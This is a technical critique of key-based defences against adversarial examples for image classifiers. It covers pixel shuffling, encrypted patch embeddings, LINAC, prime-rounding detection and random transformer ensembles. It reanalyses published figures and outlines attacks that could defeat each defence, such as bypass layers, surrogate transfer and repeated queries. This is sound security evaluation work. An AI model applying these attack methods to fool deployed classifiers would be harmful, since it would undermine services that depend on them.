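With the same key, examples made on the shuffled model reduced accuracy to 0%. Only the right-hand column supports Tanaka and colleagues' conclusion that the keys make attacks transfer less well. In the left-hand column, an attacker who ignores the defence and uses an undefended network reduces the 4-by-4 model's accuracy to 2.71%. An undefended ResNet-50 keeps slightly more, 4.84%, under the same attack, so switching to another architecture gave a little more protection than the key did.

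The image size partly explains this. Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the 32-by-32 images to 224 by 224 to suit pre-trained networks, so each original pixel became a 7-by-7 square. A 4-by-4 block covers about a third of one original pixel, and shuffling it does little except mix the colour channels. A 16-by-16 block covers about five original pixels, which is closer to the original defence with 2-by-2 blocks. Even with 16-by-16 blocks, the defended network classified fewer than half of the images correctly under the attack from an undefended network.

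The two columns differ so much because adversarial examples made on a shuffled model seem to transfer badly to any other model. The shuffled model's gradient is arranged according to its own key, and a different key scrambles it again. A defence can therefore look strong when tested with a guessed key, even though a simpler attack would break it.

In 2023, AprilPyone MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya ran AutoAttack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the original shuffling defence, at a budget of 4/255. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* reports that the model's accuracy was 75.69% on clean images, 66.95% on adversarial examples made with the public pre-trained model, and 10.06% against an attacker who used a guessed key. The paper describes this attacker as fine-tuning the public model with a guessed key, but a footnote says the ResNet-50 was attacked under its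 own original threat model, so the attacker may have used the defended model's actual weights.

An attacker without the key could make the defended classifier get wrong about 87% of the images it had classified correctly. In the original ImageNet tests, PGD with a guessed key had a success rate of 5.69%, at twice the budget. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung and colleagues repeat the ResNet-50's other two figures but leave the cell for the guessed-key attack empty.

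### Encrypted patch embeddings

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* accepts that adaptive attacks can get around the earlier defence, and proposes a replacement. It uses ConvMixer, a convolutional network that starts with a patch embedding, as a vision transformer does. The owner starts from a public model trained on ImageNet and does the following:

1. Choose a secret key and shuffle the training images in 7-by-7 blocks, the same size as the patches.
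2. Freeze the main part of the network, called the backbone.
3. Train only the patch embedding and the final layer, the classifier head, on the shuffled images for one epoch.
4. Repeat this with other keys if desired. The experiments used up to five.
5. For each new image, pick one of the keys at random, shuffle the image with it, and use the matching embedding and head.

The attacker knows the method, the training data and the backbone's weights, but not the keys, the embeddings or the heads. The table shows results under AutoAttack at 4/255, first with adversarial examples generated on the public model and then with examples generated on a copy the attacker fine-tuned with a guessed key.

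| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack from the public model | Attack from a guessed-key model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ConvMixer | 80.15% | 0.00% | not applicable |
| One secret embedding | 71.98% | 64.74% | 70.65% |
| Three secret embeddings | 71.43% | 64.75% | 70.05% |
| Five secret embeddings | 71.55% | 64.74% | 70.05% |

Under the weaker attack in the L2 norm, with ε = 0.5, the defended models kept between 69.64% and 71.47%. Adding more embeddings made almost no difference in either norm.

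The designers also tested expectation over transformation (EOT), where the attacker trains several embeddings with guessed keys and averages over them. On 1,000 images that the five-embedding model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 8.46% with one embedding, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. The designers consider these rates low, but the rate was still rising with the number of embeddings when they stopped at five. An attacker could train dozens more, since each takes only one epoch.

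The tests leave out the transfer attacks that had worked best on the original defence. Rusu and colleagues got their strongest transfer results from adversarially trained networks, and such models have been published for ImageNet. The proposed use is an online service that classifies images from the public, yet none of the tested attacks queried the defended classifier. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), by the same research group, states that key-based defences are not robust against query attacks such as Square Attack. It also states that attacks don't break these defences unless the key leaks, which PBA had already disproved for attackers who have the model's weights.

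### What the new threat model hides

PBA no longer works directly, because the attacker doesn't have the complete classifier. The attacker can freeze the public backbone and train a new first layer and head on ordinary images, but this only produces another version of the public model. Attacks from the public model had already left the defended classifier with 64.74% accuracy.

The designers removed PBA's main requirement by assuming that the attacker knows less. AprilPyone and Kiya had claimed that a short key was enough even if someone stole the model. Now the secret also includes the embedding and the head, which together have about 880,000 weights, or 4% of the network. This is closer to the assumption Taran and colleagues made in 2018, when they considered only a grey-box attacker, except that their attacker could query the classifier.

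In the designers' favour, ciphers also have secret values besides the key. AES expands its key into a series of round keys, and hiding those does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle. The owner similarly computes the secret embedding and head from the key, the public model and the training data, and can replace them after one epoch of training. The threat model is reasonable if the owner can keep these weights hidden.

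But the key may account for little of the secrecy. Because the blocks coincide with the patches, a secret embedding E applied after a permutation P is equivalent to an unkeyed embedding EP. The attacker lacks EP and the head, but if they had EP, they wouldn't need to separate P from E. The paper does not test a ConvMixer whose owner retrains the embedding and head on ordinary images and keeps them secret, so the results don't show how much protection the shuffling adds beyond hiding the weights. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, found that encrypting ConvMixer models did not reduce transfer any further.

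The loss of accuracy on clean images may also be part of the protection. If the owner set E to E₀P⁻¹, where E₀ is the public embedding, and kept the public head, the model would have the full 80.15% accuracy but no protection, since the public model would be a perfect surrogate. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) describes such a keyed conversion for private images. The owner's embedding, trained for one epoch, is less accurate and protects the classifier only because it differs from E₀P⁻¹. The designers hope to improve clean accuracy in future work, but would have to do so without moving back towards the public model.

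Kiya, Iijima and colleagues proposed the same conversion for vision transformers, and pointed out that it makes the key easy to update. But the owner has to hide the embedding, because E₀P⁻¹ has the same columns as E₀ in a different order. Anyone with both matrices can match the columns and read off the permutation without training anything. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme ran white-box experiments on a different kind of key-based network and extracted bits of the secret key with relatively little effort. Weights trained or converted to work with a key can contain a lot of information about it.

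### A separate key for every device

MaungMaung and colleagues later applied the shuffling to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and proposed giving every phone or car a classifier with its own key. Adversarial examples that an attacker computes on one compromised device should then not work on the others. The attacker again knows the public model and the training data but not the target's weights.

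The designers either fine-tuned the whole network or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to them. LoRA trained 1.38 million weights, compared with 86.57 million for full fine-tuning. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training and block size | Clean accuracy | Attack from the public model | Attack from a guessed-key model |
|---|---|---|---|
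| Full, 4-by-4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full, 8-by-8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| Full, 16-by-16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA, 4-by-4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA, 8-by-8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA, 16-by-16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The fully fine-tuned models show that a keyed model can nearly match the public model's clean accuracy of 85.10% and still differ enough from that model to resist adversarial examples made on it. They did better than the ConvMixer on every measure in the table.

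With LoRA and 16-by-16 blocks, robust accuracy was 78.96% in one test and 0.73% in the other. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't let the patch embedding fully learn the shuffling. The rank they chose supports this, because a rank of 16 lets LoRA change the embedding in at most 16 independent directions, and undoing a random permutation of the 768 values in a patch would normally take hundreds. The network probably learned features that shuffling doesn't change instead, such as the average brightness of a block. Models with different keys would then be nearly the same, and an attack on one would work on all.

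These results are also a reason for caution about the fully fine-tuned models. When tested only on examples from the public model, the worst LoRA model looked as robust as the fully fine-tuned ones. Those have been tested against only one other kind of surrogate, and nobody outside the group appears to have published a test of them or of the encrypted patch embeddings.

The proposed use could allow stronger attacks. A device that classifies images by itself has to store both the weights and the key, so a buyer could extract them and compute adversarial examples with the correct key. The shuffling would then give that device no protection. To attack other people's devices, the buyer could extract the models from several devices and look for perturbations that fool all of them. This would be a form of EOT over real keys. MaungMaung and colleagues tested transfer from models with guessed keys,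 but did not report an attack that combined several of those models.

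## Secret transformations that are not permutations: LINAC and prime rounding

A linear layer can represent any permutation of pixels, which is why parametric bypass approximation (PBA) could replace the secret shuffling so completely. A nonlinear keyed transformation should be harder to replace. Rusu and colleagues built one, LINAC (Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding), and devised PBA partly to challenge it.

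### A small network for every image

In LINAC, the software trains a small network Φ on each image before classifying it. This network takes the position p of a pixel and outputs a colour. The software adjusts its weights to reduce

Σ ‖Φ(p) − x(p)‖², summed over all pixel positions p,

where x(p) is the true colour at p. Researchers call the result an implicit neural representation, because the weights now describe the picture. The classifier, however, receives neither the weights nor the colours, but the activations halfway through the small network. For a CIFAR-10 image, the procedure is as follows:

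1. Use the secret key to seed a random number generator, and draw the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units.
2. Go through the image's pixels in batches of 32, in an order drawn from the same generator. After each batch, adjust the weights to reduce the error.
3. Stop after ten passes through the image, or 320 adjustments.
4. Run the network once more at every pixel position and record the 256 activations in its middle hidden layer.
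5. Pass the resulting 32-by-32-by-256 array to the classifier, which the owner has trained on such arrays.

The 64-bit key makes the starting weights and pixel order the same for every image, so the transformation involves no fresh randomness. Rusu and colleagues found that a classifier can learn from these arrays because the starting weights are shared. If every image had its own starting weights, the middle units would presumably mean something different for each image.

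LINAC doesn't preserve distances between images, as a permutation does. It could therefore make some adversarial examples disappear instead of only hiding them.

Fitting the small network takes about as much computation as running the classifier, a very large WideResNet-70-16, so the defence roughly doubles the computation needed for both training and use. Fitting also takes more computation as the number of pixels grows, and a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Rusu and colleagues left larger images for future work.

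### Why the fitting stops early

The small network has about 269,000 weights, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so with enough training the network can reproduce the image almost perfectly. Rusu and colleagues trained it for 100 passes and gave the classifier its output colours instead of its middle activations. Clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, but the defence offered no robustness, because an attacker could treat the transformation as if it left the image unchanged.

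After ten passes, the remaining error is about 8 grey levels per colour value, roughly the usual perturbation budget. Networks of this kind tend to learn the broad shapes of an image before its fine detail. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, suggest that the fitting therefore "scrubs" out an adversarial perturbation, which is mostly fine detail. The classifiers they studied read a fitted network's parameters and used no secret key, but the same reasoning should apply to LINAC.

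The table shows how the number of passes affected accuracy. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) on a surrogate model that other researchers had adversarially trained for the L2 norm.

| Passes through the image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74% | 49.01% | 70.65% |
| 10 (the setting used) | 93.08% | 44.06% | 74.19% |
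| 20 | 95.41% | 38.56% | 76.28% |
| 50 | 95.87% | 35.90% | 78.06% |

Stopping earlier clearly helps against attacks in the L-infinity norm, where 57% of the correctly classified images survive with five passes and 37% with 50. In the L2 norm, about 80% survive regardless of the number of passes, so early stopping seems to make little difference. Rusu and colleagues chose ten passes mainly for speed and to match the clean accuracy of good adversarially trained models, about 93%.

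### Guessed keys and surrogate models

Rusu and colleagues first tried to guess the key by drawing 100,000 keys at random and measuring the classifier's accuracy with each on 100 test images. The average was about 30% and the best was 57%, compared with 93.08% for the correct key on the full test set. Chance would be 10%, so a wrong key still preserves some information about the image, but not enough to replace the correct key. An attacker also can't improve a guess step by step, as in the swap-based search for bit-flipping keys, because two seeds that differ in one bit give unrelated starting weights.

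They then ran transfer attacks from 23 surrogate models, including one undefended network, two adversarially trained networks, and ten LINAC classifiers trained with the ten best guessed keys.

The last ten were for backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attacker without the key can't run the real transformation forwards, so Rusu and colleagues changed LINAC to output the reconstructed colours, used the guessed keys to train classifiers on these outputs, and attacked those classifiers instead. The table gives robust accuracy under the same combination of four attacks that they used on pixel shuffling.

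| Source of the adversarial examples | Robust accuracy, L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Ten LINAC models with guessed keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Ten reconstruction models (BPDA) | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 39.20% | 71.92% |
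| All 23 surrogates together | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| PBA | 35.32% | 61.23% |

Each of the ten LINAC models with guessed keys, used alone as a surrogate, left about 82% accuracy in the L-infinity norm, which was no better for the attacker than using the undefended network. The best surrogate was an adversarially trained network without LINAC. This fits the scrubbing explanation, because adversarially trained surrogates tend to produce smoother changes, which the small network learns early.

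The choice of attack mattered almost as much as the choice of surrogate. With PBA, AutoAttack alone left 68.34% accuracy in the L-infinity norm, while PGD left 44.05%. AutoAttack probably did worse because it stops perturbing an image once the surrogate misclassifies it, which leaves examples that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary. An evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have reported almost twice the upper bound of 35.32%.

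### What PBA revealed about the classifier

For LINAC, the attacker's substitute layer was a single convolution with 3-by-3 filters, which turned the three colour channels into the 256 channels the classifier takes as input. It had only 7,168 weights, and Rusu and colleagues trained it in front of the frozen classifier for 100 epochs.

This "bypass classifier" reached 95.35% accuracy on clean test images, higher than the real system's 93.08%. The classifier thus works well without LINAC, even though its owner trained it only on LINAC's activations. But PGD reduced the bypass classifier's accuracy to 0%. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the trained weights add no robustness, and that any apparent robustness comes from LINAC hindering the attacker.

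Unlike with a permutation, the 0% doesn't prove that every image has an adversarial example against the real system, because the convolution can produce arrays that LINAC never would, and LINAC may remove part of a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. Adversarial examples for the bypass classifier reduced the real one's accuracy from 93.08% to 35.32%. Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of both and found those of the bypass classifier much smoother, which may explain why many of the examples failed.

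True robust accuracy is probably well below 35%. Rusu and colleagues give no combined figure for PBA and the 23 surrogates, and combining them could only lower the measured accuracy. Their bypass was also about as simple as possible. An attacker could use a deeper network, or LINAC's own fitting procedure with learnable starting weights. Even 35.32% is less than half the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained models.

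How much the key contributes is unclear, because the LINAC paper's tables include no attack by someone who has it. The paper does test JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail but has no key. At a quality setting of 10, accuracy fell from 81.17% to 2.26% under L-infinity attacks, so losing detail is not enough to protect a classifier when the attacker can run the transformation. But LINAC is also much slower and harder to differentiate than JPEG, which would hinder an attacker even if LINAC had no key.

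Rusu and colleagues explicitly make no claims of robustness for LINAC. They also assumed that the attacker cannot query the defended classifier with chosen images. They therefore ran Square Attack on surrogates, and a direct query attack on the defended classifier remains untested.

No later attack on LINAC itself seems to have appeared, but Shor and colleagues studied related classifiers that take fitted networks as input. These looked more robust than ordinary classifiers under standard white-box attacks, even though they used no key or robust training. Shor and colleagues attributed this to obfuscated gradients, since the attacker has to differentiate through the whole fitting process, and found that the robustness had limits under attacks that don't use gradients. Some of LINAC's apparent robustness may also come from obfuscated gradients.

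They also developed less computationally demanding attacks on such systems. One starts from the parameters already fitted to the clean image and differentiates through only a few more fitting steps. Another runs all the steps but computes gradients through short segments at a time. *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* describes a third, which trains fast stand-in models to imitate the slow fitting process and then runs standard attacks through them. An attacker who obtained the LINAC key could try any of these methods.

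### Rounding pixels to secret primes

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, use a secret transformation for a different purpose. Their system, developed at Fujitsu, leaves the classifier as it is and tries to detect adversarial images. It transforms each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

1. Multiply the value by 10ᵏ, where k is a whole number, and drop the fraction.
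2. Find the nearest prime numbers below and above the result.
3. Round down if the secret bit for this position is 0, and up if it is 1.
4. Divide by 10ᵏ.

With k = 2, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. The output is 0.37 or 0.41, depending on the secret bit. Changing the input from 0.38 to 0.385 doesn't change the output, because 0.385 also becomes 38. Kaul and colleagues call this absorption. Each position has its own bit, so there are 2³⁰⁷² possible keys for a CIFAR-10 image.

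The detector compares the classifier's embedding, which is the list of features the network computes just before choosing a class, with the prime-rounded image. An adversarial perturbation has to change the embedding considerably to change the predicted class. Prime rounding is supposed to absorb much of the perturbation, so the rounded image should change little. A mismatch between the two would then reveal the attack.

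To measure the mismatch, the software finds the image's eight nearest neighbours among reference images, once by distance between embeddings and once by distance between prime-rounded images. It compares the two groups using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the points of one group with those of the other so that distances between points in one group are as close as possible to the corresponding distances in the other. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the average squared difference that remains. For example, if one group is a pair of points 3 apart and the other a pair 1 apart, the best matching leaves a squared difference of (3 − 1)² = 4 between different points and 0 between a point and itself, for an average of 2.

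The software also compares the neighbours' class labels in two ways, then repeats all three comparisons with three cluster centres instead of the nearest neighbours. A support vector machine, a standard classifier trained on clean and attacked images, uses the resulting six numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

### Detection results

Kaul and colleagues tested the detector with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared it with older detectors. The table shows the share of images that each detector correctly labelled as clean or attacked, so random guessing would score about 50%.

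| Attack | Prime rounding | Mahalanobis detector | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.9% | 68.9% | 82.7% |
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.0% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Square Attack | 97.6% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Rotation by 8 degrees | 95.9% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 49.8% | 51.7% |

The strongest competitor, a 2023 detector that tests many perturbed copies of an image, came close on PGD with 97.5% but was further behind on Square Attack with 91.9%. On ImageNet, prime rounding scored between 95.6% and 97.8% on six attacks. After training on PGD and a one-step gradient attack, it also worked on attacks it had not been trained on, scoring 97.5% on Carlini and Wagner's attack and 93.5% on Square Attack.

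These are good results against attackers who don't know about the detector. If half of the test images were clean, the AutoAttack figures imply that the detector also flags about 1.6% of clean images. That may be too many for a service that is rarely attacked. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false. The high score on rotation is also partly a drawback, because people often take slightly tilted photographs, which the detector may flag.

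### The theorem behind the detector

The main theorem in *Provable Adversarial Detection* concerns the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance between an image's two groups of nearest neighbours. Write G_clean for this quantity before an attack and G_adv for the same quantity afterwards. Kaul and colleagues derive a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each, and conclude that with high probability

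|G_adv − G_clean| ≥ max(L_adv − U_clean, L_clean − U_adv, 0).

If the right-hand side is positive and the software can estimate the distances accurately enough, a simple threshold separates clean images from adversarial ones. They argue that the gap grows in proportion to dσ²ε², minus a term for the spread of the clean neighbours in the prime-rounded space. Here d is the number of input values, ε is the perturbation budget and σ is a constant that describes how sensitive the embedding is. The argument relies on several assumptions, including these:

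- Distances between clean embeddings cluster tightly around a typical value.
- A perturbation within the budget moves the embedding by no more than √d·σ·ε, as a root mean square.
- The perturbation doesn't change which reference images are the nearest neighbours.

The assumption about movement sets only an upper limit, so it can't show that an attack moves the embedding far enough to notice. When Kaul and colleagues substitute this limit into their lower bound for G_adv, the bound shrinks as ε grows, the opposite of what they conclude. The assumption about neighbours is also hard to accept, because the detector is meant to work on images whose embeddings have jumped into another class's cluster, where they would have different neighbours.

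Measurements by Kaul and colleagues suggest that the guaranteed gap is zero in practice. With eight neighbours, U_clean is at least 3.5(r + s)², where r and s are the distances to the furthest neighbour in the embedding and in the prime-rounded space. L_adv is at most γ²/2, where γ measures how clearly an attacked image's neighbours split into a near group and a far group. They report γ = 3.567 for one case. L_adv − U_clean can then be positive only if s is below 1.35. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means that the root-mean-square difference from each of the eight neighbours must be less than about 6 grey levels per colour value, and different photographs are almost never that similar. The other difference, L_clean − U_adv, can also be positive only if the neighbours are very close together in the prime-rounded space.

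This assumes plain Euclidean distances between colour values from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definitions. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees depend on their assumptions and cover only local neighbourhoods. The case for the detector therefore depends on the experiments.

### How little the key changes

A key can hide something from an attacker only if it noticeably changes the transformation. Prime rounding can't move a value further than the gap between two neighbouring primes, and these gaps are small compared with 10ᵏ. The table compares the largest move with one grey level of an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.0039).

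| k | Largest gap between primes below 10ᵏ | Largest move of a colour value | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.020 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.0036 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 72 | 0.00072 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 114 | 0.000114 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 220 | 0.0000022 | 0.0006 |

Kaul and colleagues use k = 4 for several of their calculations. Multiplying by 10,000 then puts neighbouring grey levels about 39 apart, and no gap between primes in this range is wider than 36. Two different grey levels therefore never round to the same prime under the same secret bit, so the rounding absorbs no change to an 8-bit image, whatever the key. Even for values between grey levels, it can absorb a change of at most about 0.0018, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 is 17 times larger.

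Kaul and colleagues concede that most attacks exceed the absorption limit, and argue that crossing from one gap to another also creates a detectable mismatch. This largely abandons the original idea that the prime-rounded image stays fixed while the embedding moves. They also write that the rounding scatters images and destroys their spatial coherence. But at k = 4, it can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2, whereas unrelated images are typically more than ten apart. If an image's neighbours in this space belong to many classes, the more likely reason is that raw pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

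Their list of detector settings for the main experiments doesn't include k, but they tested values from 3 to 8, and average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7%. They interpret this as robustness to the choice of k. It is also strong evidence that the secret rounding contributes almost nothing, since at k = 8 it changes each value by less than a thousandth of a grey level. The detector would then effectively be comparing the embedding with the original pixels.

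Kaul and colleagues conclude that the structure of the primes is essential, because accuracy fell from 94% to about 62% when they replaced prime rounding with uniform, logarithmic or Fibonacci rounding. But uniform rounding with steps as fine as the prime gaps at k = 8 would also leave the image practically unchanged, and should work just as well. The alternatives may have used much coarser steps, but the paper doesn't give the step sizes.

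### An attacker who averages over the secret bits

Kaul and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits. This attacker looks for an image x, close to the original x₀, that maximises

L(f(x), y) − λ · E_b[C(x, x₀; b)],

where L is the classification loss, C measures how far the features of x have moved from those of x₀, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The average E_b runs over random guesses at the secret bits, including guesses that favour rounding up or down. This is expectation over transformation applied to an unknown key. C adds up the change in the embedding and the change in the features of the prime-rounded image, and a second version counts the embedding twice.

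Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. Kaul and colleagues call these results strong, but the accuracy figures include clean images. If half of the images were clean and the detector still passed 98% of those, between 18% and 30% of the attacked images escaped detection.

The attack was also poorly designed for its purpose. The attacker tried to change the predicted class while keeping the embedding fixed, but these goals conflict because the classifier chooses the class from the embedding. The detector only checks whether the embedding's neighbourhood looks like that of a clean image, so the embedding doesn't need to stay fixed. An attacker could instead push the embedding towards that of a real image from another class, or directly minimise the support vector machine's score.

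Averaging over the secret bits was probably unnecessary as well. At k = 4 or above, an attacker can ignore the key and use the unrounded image instead of the rounded one, with an error of less than one grey level per value. The rounding has no useful gradient, but the identity function would approximate it almost perfectly in both the forward and backward passes. Kaul and colleagues did not report such an attack, and no independent test of their detector seems to have appeared yet.

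## Attacks through queries alone: encrypted vision transformers and AI-Guardian

An online service that keeps its key secret still uses that key to scramble every image it receives. An attacker with neither the key nor the model's weights can therefore submit images and read the scores it returns. Square Attack needs only this access, because it works by trial and error on the scores.

### Query attacks on a single keyed model

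In their first query tests on block-wise shuffling, the designers had made the attacker use a wrong key. Later that year, in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) let the attacker see outputs computed with the correct key. They ran Square Attack with 2,000 queries, as well as two other query attacks, SPSA and NATTACK. SPSA estimates the gradient by nudging the image in random directions and comparing the scores. NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations that are likely to fool the classifier. The table shows attack success rates at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

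| Model | Clean accuracy | SPSA | NATTACK | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 95.45% | 100.00% | 99.64% | 99.19% |
| Whole-image permutation | 65.16% | 99.70% | 99.40% | 98.80% |
| 4-by-4 shuffling | 91.84% | 99.71% | 99.90% | 98.86% |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.80% | 33.47% | 40.06% | 33.50% |
| Voting ensemble of nine keyed models | 95.56% | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |

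Neither keyed model did noticeably better than the undefended one. This is expected, because a permutation doesn't change the distance between an adversarial example and its original image, and a query attack searches for such examples directly. A form of adversarial training that takes little compute and uses no secret stopped about two thirds of the attacks.

### The voting ensemble of 2020

The last row of the table shows AprilPyone and Kiya's remedy. They trained nine networks with different keys and chose the label by vote. One of the nine, the front-end model, shuffles pixels in 16-by-16 blocks, and the other eight use 2-by-2 blocks. The service returns the winning label and the class probabilities from the front-end model alone.

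So the attacker in these tests tuned perturbations against one model but had to fool a majority of nine. This was in effect a transfer attack from the front-end model, and a weak one, because a network trained on 16-by-16 blocks differs a lot from one trained on 2-by-2 blocks. The arrangement is also strange for honest users, because the probabilities would contradict the label on about a fifth of ordinary images or more. In the earlier tests, a single ResNet-18 with 16-by-16 blocks had 76.22% clean accuracy, compared with 95.56% for the vote.

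Another of AprilPyone and Kiya's results suggests a better attack. When all nine models used 2-by-2 blocks, SPSA succeeded on 58.33% of images, although the attacker still saw the scores of only one model. Perturbations evidently transfer between 2-by-2 models with different keys. An attacker could therefore train a 2-by-2 model with any key, run a gradient attack on it, and submit the resulting images to the ensemble, without needing the front-end model's output. They could also use an attack that relies only on labels, since the service returns the real label. AprilPyone and Kiya test neither attack.

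### Choosing among keyed transformers at random

The same group later moved to vision transformers and replaced the misleading front end with randomness. Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble*, fine-tuned four copies of a public transformer, each on images shuffled with a different key in 16-by-16 blocks. For every submitted image, the software does the following:

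1. Make four shuffled versions of the image, one for each key.
2. Run each version through the model trained with that key.
3. Pick three or all four of the outputs at random.
4. Return the average of the outputs it picked.

Square Attack succeeded on 98.43% of CIFAR-10 images when the ensemble always averaged all four outputs, and on 22.21% when it chose outputs at random. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* extended the tests to ImageNet and to five models. The table below gives accuracies at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. APGD is one of the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack.

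| Data set | Model | Clean | APGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended transformer | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | One keyed transformer | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed ensemble of four | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random three or four of four | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random three, four or five of five | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |
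| ImageNet | Fixed ensemble of four | 79.82% | 79.83% | 7.37% | 7.37% |
| ImageNet | Random three or four of four | 79.75% | 79.76% | 67.01% | 66.33% |

A single keyed transformer performs very well against APGD but slightly worse than an undefended model against Square Attack. A fixed ensemble of four barely helps, because the attacker can query the average of four networks just as they would query one. Nearly all the protection against queries comes from choosing among the transformers at random.

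The APGD column is suspicious because the attack left accuracy at 98.22%, compared with 98.20% before. The most likely reason is that, without the keys, its gradients didn't help it find adversarial inputs. When the attacker knew all four keys, APGD reduced the random ensemble's accuracy to 0.26%. An attacker with stolen weights might not need the keys either. The blocks here coincide with the transformer's patches, so an attacker using parametric bypass approximation (PBA) would only have to learn one 768-by-768 matrix in front of each model. The designers don't report trying this.

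This also undermines their comparison with RobustBench. They compare their 76.29% on CIFAR-10 with 71.07% for the best listed model at the time, and their 66.33% on ImageNet with 59.56%. But the listed models faced an attacker who knew everything about them, and against such an attacker the random ensemble drops to 0.26% on CIFAR-10.

The tests with leaked keys reveal more about the effect of the random choice. One leaked key made little difference. With two, Iijima and colleagues fooled the fixed ensemble on 97.25% of images and the random one on 71.74%. Suppose the software chooses between using three and four outputs with equal probability, then picks which ones. Both compromised models would take part in three draws out of four. If the attack works as often in those draws as it did on the fixed ensemble, and fails in the rest, it should succeed about 73% of the time, close to the measured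 figure. On this reading, the random choice gave the service a one-in-four chance of leaving out a compromised model but didn't make the images any less adversarial. The attacker could submit the same image again.

### What repeated queries could recover

Four models allow only five selections (all four or any three), and five models allow 16. Drawing one of five selections at random provides about 2.3 bits of randomness, compared with 64 bits or more for a typical key.

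Even so little randomness can disrupt Square Attack. Suppose the four models give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Depending on which models are selected, the service returns 0.50, 0.57, 0.60, 0.63 or 0.70 for the same image. A useful patch might lower the true probability by 0.01, much less than the difference between most of these scores. The attack also keeps the best score so far. If a lucky draw returns 0.50, the attacker will reject most later patches, even good ones, because their draws come out higher.

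But the noise has a convenient average. Write sᵢ(x) for the scores of model i. Every model is equally likely to take part, so the expected answer is

E[answer] = (s₁(x) + s₂(x) + s₃(x) + s₄(x)) / 4.

This is what the fixed ensemble returns, so an attacker who submits each candidate image several times and averages the answers is again attacking the fixed ensemble. Square Attack reduced that ensemble's accuracy to 1.54%.

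If the service returns precise scores, the attacker can find the fixed ensemble's answer without averaging over a large sample, because each image has only five possible answers and their plain average is the fixed ensemble's answer. In the example, (0.50 + 0.57 + 0.60 + 0.63 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.60. If all five are equally likely, the attacker needs 11.4 submissions on average to see them all. An attack of 2,000 queries would then take about 23,000, which is inconvenient but far from a cryptographic barrier. The resulting images would fool the average of all four models but might still fail on some groups of three, so the attacker would want to push them a little past the decision boundary.

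The owner could make this harder by rounding the scores or limiting the number of queries. Making the selection depend on the image, so that repeated submissions get the same answer, would help less, because changing one pixel by one grey level would produce a new selection.

None of the three papers that propose the defence reports a test with repeated queries. Two are named above, and the third, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), is a shorter account with nearly the same CIFAR-10 figures. The 76.50% is therefore an upper bound, because the attack that produced it wasn't designed for a classifier whose answers change. I don't expect the figure to hold against an attack that was.

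### AI-Guardian's secret trigger

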